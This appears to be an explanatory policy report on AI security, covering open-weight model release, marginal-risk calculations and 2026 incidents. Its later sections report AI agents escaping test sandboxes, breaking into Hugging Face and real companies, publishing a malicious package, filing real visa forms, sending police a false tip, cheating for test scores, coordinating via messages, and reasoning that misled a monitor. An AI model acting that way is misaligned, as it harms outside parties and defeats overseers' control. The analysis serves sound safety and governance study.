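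Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its compute while America cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. In the first case, if five American companies each had an equal share of the country's compute and China put all of its own into one project, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. The argument is strongest if the American government could make the companies share their compute in an emergency, which would be politically difficult and take time.

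The second objection makes a safety policy depend on the success of a security policy. If the United States held back, it would need the licences, location checks and customs enforcement to keep working for as long as it did so. It could hold back for longer if China slowed down too, but China would have to let inspectors into places like Horinger. China has little reason to agree while the United States is using everything it learns about Chinese data centres to keep chips out of them.

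## Should the weights of capable models be public?

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so people can download, run and modify these open-weight models without asking the developer.

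Developers can publish a model's weights, the methods that produced them, and findings about how the model fails, but many publish only the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. None of the 16 notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) met a similar standard, because none came with a full account of its data.

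Weights and methods help different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model, while a scientific insight is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves. A security analyst who worries about criminals will therefore want to restrict weights, but one who worries about China will care at least as much about methods, because a rival with plenty of chips could use them to build its next model too.

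Safety engineers usually want to see how a system was built and tested. They judge an autopilot partly by how its makers wrote and checked the requirements, and anyone testing a language model needs to know whether the test questions were in its training data. They also want findings about failures to be shared. Computer security specialists mostly agree, provided the software's maker first has time to repair the flaw. Biosecurity specialists are more cautious, as in the dispute over the bird flu papers, because some dangers can't be fixed quickly. Safety engineers and security specialists each disagree among themselves about whether weights should be public.

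### Keeping weights secret

The main security argument for keeping weights secret is that publication can't be undone. A company that catches a customer writing ransomware with its model can close the account, but it can do nothing about a downloaded copy.

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in compute. With some models, attackers would not need to do this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in American government tests, a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, complied with every request for help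 with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

Public weights also benefit rival states. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models to process intelligence.

Secret weights still need protection from thieves. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal them and described five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought no company could yet reach the highest level, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies. If a company keeps its weights from the public but foreign spies steal them, the most dangerous adversaries gain a model that most defenders lack.

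Developers can also give a model to some people before others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

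The restriction was brief. On 2 June, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reported that more partners in more countries would get access. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards covering hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that existing partners got a separate version, Mythos 5, and that Anthropic would lift some of that version's safeguards.

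Later that month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up so much that such restrictions no longer mattered. By September an American developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's partners had a head start of roughly five months. That is short, but "moot" goes too far, because a company like Apple, one of the partners, can protect a great many people with one update. The head start helped organisations much less if they write their own software or run old equipment that no longer gets updates.

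### Publishing weights to gain influence

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish weights but left the decision to them. The administration reasoned that businesses and universities around the world might adopt open models as standards, and it wanted those standards to be American.

China has gone further in this direction. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which cheap open models attract users, whose improvements attract more users. Developers had by then made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Daniels and Dohmen's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026) recommends stronger American support for open models, permissive licences and recalibrated export controls. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls for a legal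 safe harbour for open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress in September.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the subjects of the investigation included the models' origins and training, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

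The chairs had good evidence that companies were choosing Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of these models would not have shown up in spending figures. These details come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

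The chairs compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers and copy their abilities. Last, they cite attacks in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

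The 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a list of the AI components in each product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer has a dispute with the customer, and the committees accept that running one on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But companies could still depend on later versions. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A model might also have harmful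 behaviours that ordinary tests miss.

The recommendations would do more to reduce dependence on Chinese models than to stop attackers. A ban on Chinese models in federal work would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading one, and a good American open model would give that criminal another option. People who want to compete with China for users and people who want to keep dangerous tools from criminals both cite national security, but only the first group wants capable weights published.

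In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) tries to satisfy both by proposing that the US make safer American open models a national priority. This would help with accidents and casual misuse, since most users barely modify the models they download. It would do little to stop determined attackers until safeguards become much harder to remove.

### Inspection without recall

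Safety engineers have their own reasons to like published weights. Outsiders, including researchers the developer would never have invited, can study how the model works inside. They can also repeat each other's tests, because a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that closed developers regularly retire their models, after which nobody can reproduce experiments on them.

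Open weights also reduce dependence on one supplier. If a thousand hospitals rely on the same closed model, one bad update could affect them all at once, just as one maintenance error can disable both of a reactor's pumps. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a statement warning that a few closed models could become single points of failure. The engineering argument is sound, although some signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Open models might also fail together, though, because the 100,000 variants of Qwen have common ancestors and may have inherited the same faults.

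*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. To a safety engineer this is a serious admission. When an aircraft maker discovers a cracked part, it knows which airlines have the aircraft, and a regulator can order them to replace the part or stop flying. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one. It also can't warn users, because it doesn't know who they are, and it has no record of use that would let it learn from near misses.

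There are also no settled norms for dividing the duty of care between the developer of an open model and the people who adapt it, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Removing the safeguards takes far less compute than that, so someone who does so would not normally take on those duties.

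Developers who get only one chance to find a fault should test more before release, as spacecraft builders do, but few seem to. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

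Some control over a model remains possible after its weights are published. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rent it, and the companies that host well-known models can watch for abuse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Neither approach works on models small enough to run on a laptop.

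A developer can provide some of the benefits of openness without publishing weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considers alternatives such as giving selected researchers deeper access. These researchers could inspect the model and run repeatable tests if the developer kept old versions available, but the developer would still choose who got access.

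### How far behind are open models?

Many defenders of publication argue that open models trail the best closed ones, so the world has time to adjust. The size of the lag depends on what one measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for hacking skills alone, as does Britain's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

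| Estimate | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |

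By Raschka's measure, Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model, then drops. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 in hacking, so open models have been catching up in that area.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because some open models were trained on the public questions or similar ones.

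### Who gains more from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version at first because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and reviews. Critics used ideas from computer security to argue that attackers would soon build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students then made and published a copy to prove that others could soon build one.

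Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that computer security was a good comparison. They asked whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, which they called its offence-defence balance.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and on whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made tools and weights widen this group because they leave less work to do.

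The same two conditions apply to defenders, along with three more: people must work on a solution, an effective solution must exist, and it must reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws tend to meet all five conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks meet them poorly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering meets them even less well, since knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

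Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks than the software, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

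An open model that trails the frontier by a few months helps criminals who can run a model but could never train one. It helps the strongest states less because they have their own models. Defenders gain if they lacked a good model before and if the flaws they find with it can be fixed.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues object that many researchers showed an open model could help with something harmful without checking whether a search engine or a closed model would have helped just as much. They propose six steps for estimating an open model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do. They applied the steps to the use of AI to find software flaws, but the answers they reached in early 2024 would probably be different now.

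| Step | Answer in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or states use a model to find flaws | Models can also build the attacks |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Closed models are much better than those tools, but have safeguards |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | The same, plus head starts such as Glasswing |
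| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Break-ins at South Korean banks |
| Ease of new defences | Models help defenders too | They do, but repairs must keep up with many more discoveries |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and attack gains no great advantage | Closed models lead by months, and only some defenders have unrestricted access |

Researchers judged in 2024 that the marginal risk from open models was low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made those images much easier to produce, and victims had no good defence. The judgement about software was reasonable at the time, but it depended on assumptions that later models have weakened. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for Firefox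 into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Researchers also found in 2026 that AI models running on local machines could power a self-spreading worm.

Some supporters of open models have had second thoughts. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a rush of serious software flaws in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert was also hopeful, because more people were working on repairs and the strain on emergency teams seemed to him a sign that the system was working.

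### Which assumptions change the answer?

A simple model can combine the two methods. Suppose a closed model reveals a large number of software flaws, and defenders fix half of those that remain every h months. After L months someone publishes an open model that can find the same flaws. The share still unfixed is then

2^(−L/h)

If h is 2 months, a lag of 3 months leaves 35% of the flaws for attackers, and a lag of 7 months leaves 9%. If h is 12 months, the same lags leave 84% and 67%. A few months' delay is therefore valuable only if repairs are fast. If no repair exists, as with a virus for which there is no vaccine or treatment, the share left for attackers is 100% however long the lag.

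Publication may also speed up repairs by giving good tools to defenders who had none. Suppose h is 12 months at first and falls to 6 once anyone can download the model. The total harm after attackers get the ability is proportional to the share still unfixed at that moment multiplied by h from then on.

| What happens | Unfixed when attackers get the ability | h afterwards | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
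| A developer publishes at month 3 | 84% | 6 | 5.0 |
| It waits, but a competitor publishes at month 5 | 75% | 6 | 4.5 |
| Every developer waits until month 15 | 42% | 6 | 2.5 |
| Nobody publishes, but attackers steal a closed model at month 9 | 59% | 12 | 7.1 |
| Nobody publishes, but attackers steal a closed model at month 18 | 35% | 12 | 4.2 |

The figures are invented, but the comparisons explain much of the disagreement. A developer who expects a competitor to publish two months later can truthfully say that its own release adds little harm, since the total rises only from 4.5 to 5.0. But if every developer reasons this way, the harm is twice what it would be if they all waited until month 15. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore give no weight to the argument that someone else will publish soon, and would ask what the whole field should decide. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one release,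 but a government setting a rule for all releases should use the field-wide comparison.

Theft, by contrast, can favor publication. If attackers would steal a closed model before month 15, publishing it at month 3 does less harm, because the theft would give them the ability while defenders still worked slowly. If the theft would come later or never, secrecy is better. The security case for publication is therefore strongest when AI companies guard their weights badly. It also depends on how much defenders gain. If publication cut h only from 12 months to 10, the theft would have to come within about six months for publication to do less harm than secrecy.

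Another assumption is about what attackers can get from closed models. The lag measures ability, but attackers also need a model that will help them. Fable 5 blocks requests about sensitive biology. If that safeguard holds, a poisoner would find a weaker open model without the block more useful, and the open model's marginal risk could be high even if it were seven months behind. If anyone can bypass the safeguard with a little effort, the open model adds much less risk.

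A model that stays three months behind the frontier can still do more each year, so a steady lag can also hide a growing danger. CNAS therefore argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as how far behind they are. A comparison made at release can also go out of date, because users keep modifying the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

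These arguments favour different rules for different abilities. If a model is good at hacking, its developer could delay publishing the weights until the makers of widely used software have fixed most of the flaws it can find. Waiting does not produce a similar fix for biological weapons, so a developer should keep the weights secret if tests show that the model adds much to the help people can already get in making them. The case for publishing is strong for most other uses.

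Such rules would achieve little if only American developers followed them, because the best open models are Chinese. But Beijing may be moving toward similar rules. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese policy is converging on a system in which developers would release basic abilities freely, submit frontier abilities to a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside China. A review designed to protect China might still approve a model that is dangerous mainly to foreigners.

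## Is a model that breaks its limits a faulty component or an adversary?

Chip controls and secret weights keep capable AI models away from people who might misuse them. But in 2026 several models broke into real computer systems during tests without anyone telling them to. They were working as agents, which means they could run programs and use websites for hours without checking with a person.

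People who regard a model that breaks its limits as a faulty component will look for what went wrong in its training or surroundings and repair it, while those who regard it as an adversary will expect it to look for a way around the repair.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running an unreleased research model got onto the internet, left messages for each other and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their test questions. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of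 OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. It linked this activity to the break-in and announced its part on 21 July. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

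The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, and Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

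| Model | What it did | What it made of signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database of customer records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
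| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic called the incidents serious. It also found that each model had worked alone, had pursued only the exercise and had not tried to hide what it did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

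The finding about concealment covers only those four cases. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to The Record, the institute accepted that its test design had partly enabled this, but also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

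In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In July, another model running a test on randomly selected websites sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic did not notice until late September, and the police criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating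 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) called the real-world impact of such cases "minimal" and ranked them well below the break-ins.

### Bad tests or bad models?

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the test environments, arguing that the models did not outsmart anyone and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, had reached a similar conclusion in July in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calling OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

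There is good evidence for this. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were connected to the internet, and Anthropic accepts that the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as planned. OpenAI's agents used software flaws that nobody had known about, so no standard could have required the company to repair them. But standards also call for monitoring, and OpenAI had several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server where they left the messages. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The managers in charge of the response did not know what the first team had seen in May.

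Thallam's argument shows that better isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but it doesn't explain why the models tried to get past their limits. The argument is also weaker for the October cases. An agent that fills in forms on websites is useful only if it can reach websites, so its developer can't rely on isolation and has to trust the agent to tell a practice form from a real one.

Anthropic at first held a view close to Thallam's. In July it wrote that its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", what their instructions told them. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning,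 in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The change rested partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the target was real.

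Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish the exercise with little regard for anyone who might get hurt, as a reckless employee would. If it had merely been misinformed, better information should have changed what it did, and if it had been trying to cause harm, learning that the target was real would not have stopped it. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

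OpenAI blames both its models and its own precautions. It lists four patterns of misalignment: agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from each other. Training had made some of this worse by rewarding successful cheating. But OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

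A hundredfold reduction is strong evidence that a model's surroundings matter. But OpenAI designed the test with the incident in mind, so the result may overstate how well the same safeguards would work against a different kind of misbehaviour.

### How American guidance classifies these events

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on such incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term, and the guidance applies it to agents that companies are already training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set, or the operator's ability to oversee them. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the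 action. The limits can be implicit, and an incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company.

An event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
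| A criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers | No | Yes |
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send private files to a thief | No | Yes |
| A model files visa applications on the real website | Probably | Debatable |

The hidden instruction is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in material that a model will read. The agent may break the same limits that OpenAI's agents broke, but the guidance treats its actions as instructed because the attacker directed them. This makes sense if the purpose is to learn how often agents cross limits on their own. Hoefer also thinks the two cases should be kept separate, because only prompt injection involves someone trying to make the system misbehave.

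The line is harder to draw when the instruction comes from another agent. One of OpenAI's agents had paused because it recognised that running its program on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission to proceed. If the second agent counts as an adversary, the first was acting on an adversary's instruction, and its action falls outside the definition of a control incident. It makes more sense to judge the agents as a group, as the words "one or more" in the definition allow. Nobody outside the group had directed it, so the whole event was a control incident. But if a criminal had hijacked one agent with a prompt injection and that agent had recruited nine others, investigators would have to trace the messages back to the hijacked agent before they could classify the incident.

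The visa applications meet most of the definition. The model's operator had told it to use a practice form, so filing real ones was uninstructed and outside the task. It is less clear that the filings were "significant", because the applications were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them. A regulator that counts only harm might record a near miss. But filing 20 false applications with a government seems significant enough to count, especially since the operator did not stop the model after the first. The filings may also have been a cybersecurity incident, depending on how one reads the older definition. The department said that its systems were never compromised, but the definition also covers violations of "acceptable use policies", which false applications might well break.

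The guidance classifies events without assigning blame. One of its examples of a control incident is an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, which is a fair description of Anthropic's four cases. Those cases would therefore be control incidents even if Thallam is right about their cause.

### Should the line between misuse and misalignment go?

Some people in the AI safety field want to abandon the distinction, which the guidance relies on, between people misusing a model and the model itself being misaligned. Ngo (2024) argued in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, that the distinction is not very useful for either engineers or governments. Someone who misuses an agent will tell it to do something harmful on its own, and its behaviour from then on may look just like that of a misaligned agent that nobody instructed.

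Much of the technical work is similar too. Developers need many of the same monitoring tools to watch for criminal users as for misbehaving models. A model that pretends to share its developers' aims until some signal changes its behaviour is hard to find for the same reason as a model with a secret trigger planted by an attacker. And when one AI model sends another a message that leads it to do something bad, the problem resembles a jailbreak, except that the sender isn't a person. The "GO" message, two years later, was one such case.

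The Hugging Face break-in also supports Ngo's view when seen from the victim's side. The company had to remove an intruder from its servers, and would have had to whether the intruder was a criminal, a criminal's agent or an agent looking for test answers.

Ngo thinks the size and power of the group behind the harm matter more than whether a person or a machine is in charge. Publishing a model's weights might help terrorists make a biological weapon. But if the main worry is a government's weapons programme, which will have good models anyway, publication might help defenders more. Ngo therefore proposes to study "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately.

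This term fits the incidents of 2026 badly. Filing visa forms, as one model did, is not seizing power. The closest example of a coalition was the group of OpenAI agents, some of which stopped their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the others. But that group was disorderly. Some agents interfered with each other's work, some argued about ethics, and some read the messages and refused to take part.

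Ngo's argument is strongest for defences that have to work before anyone knows who is behind an attack. Once the cause is known, the response depends on it. If a criminal gave an agent its orders, police can arrest the criminal, which may deter others. If nobody gave the orders, the developer has to change the training, the instructions or the test, or the agent will probably do the same thing again.

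### Searching without hostility

Calculations that assume random failure can underestimate the risk from a model, even one with no hostile aims. Suppose three barriers separate a test from the internet, and any one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the gap in a barrier. A faulty program that makes a single stray attempt at each will get through all three one time in a billion. An agent that tries 1,000 different things at each barrier has a 63% chance of finding each gap (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and so a 25% chance of getting through all three. If ten such agents share what they find, they make 10,000 attempts at each barrier, and all ten are almost certain to be able to get through.

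The figures are invented, but the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries. Real agents also learn from failed attempts, which makes them more dangerous than this calculation suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.

Errors in what a model reports are also systematic. A broken sensor is as likely to read too high as too low, unless something in its design favours one direction, and engineers can often correct for it by adding more sensors. Mythos 5's errors about whether its target was real mostly favoured continuing. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on the transcript, the model's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated, so it missed the incident. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might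 well have made the same mistake.

By 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had already proposed designing safeguards that should work even if a model is deliberately trying to defeat them, without having to prove that it is. They call this approach "AI control". In their first experiments, GPT-4 tried to get sabotaged code past a weaker model and a small number of human checks. A safeguard that holds against deliberate sabotage should also hold against most recklessness, and developers can't yet reliably tell the two apart, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

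But planning for an enemy can also put protection in the wrong place. In the earlier example with two sites, the best plan against a hostile attacker put seven-eighths of the protection at A, the more valuable site, and held the expected loss to 28.1. Suppose instead that the agent is indifferent to damage, wants something available at either site, and goes where it is easier to get in. If the defender gives A slightly more than half of the protection, the agent will go to B, and the expected loss falls to about 22.5. But a hostile attacker would respond to that near-even split by striking A, for an expected loss of about 37.5. The defender should therefore choose the near-even split only if the chance that the agent is indifferent to damage is above 62.5%.

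A defender can do even better by offering a harmless alternative. If the agent can get as much reward by reporting that a task is impossible, it has no need to break in, whereas a hostile attacker would try anyway.

OpenAI's figures suggest that this would matter in practice. Its test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. A model may then learn to call a task impossible when it is only difficult, but someone who thought only about adversaries would probably miss this remedy.

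### What the word "enemy" can hide

When a company describes a model as an adversary that escaped, it draws attention away from whoever built and supervised the test. Rep. Casar's office pressed Anthropic on this in a follow-up letter, asking for the second time whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs. Those questions would matter just as much if ordinary faulty equipment had caused the traffic.

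*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic way to ask these questions. It applies Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, so it counts any failure to keep a system within its limits as a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. All the incidents of 2026 were losses of control by Leveson's standard, but none was by the report's, because the developers could still shut the agents down.

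As with the Mars Polar Lander, no part has to fail for an accident to happen. Barrett and colleagues point out that a system can become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it. They examine what each controller believes about the thing it controls, and what information could correct a false belief. This method can be used to diagnose the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI without any view about what the models wanted. Anthropic's engineers wrongly believed that the exercises had no internet connection. The network traffic could have corrected them, but nobody acted on it. At OpenAI, the information reached a team in May but did not reach the people who decided to resume the tests in July.

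The method is less useful when the model itself holds the false belief. An analyst using it can identify Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation as a cause of the accident and recommend clearer evidence, but in Anthropic's experiments clearer evidence made little difference until it was overwhelming. Barrett and colleagues exclude alignment from their framework, and their work so far covers only simple control systems, not groups of interacting agents. An analyst who applied the method to OpenAI's tests could have found the missing monitors and the unshared warning, but would have needed another method to predict that agents working on separate tasks would start helping each other.

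## What should an evaluation of an AI model measure?

The break-ins of 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well AI models could hack on an attacker's behalf. The companies also learned, by accident, how the models treated people outside the exercise. A test designed to measure one of these things is usually a poor way to measure the other.

### What a model can do and what it usually does

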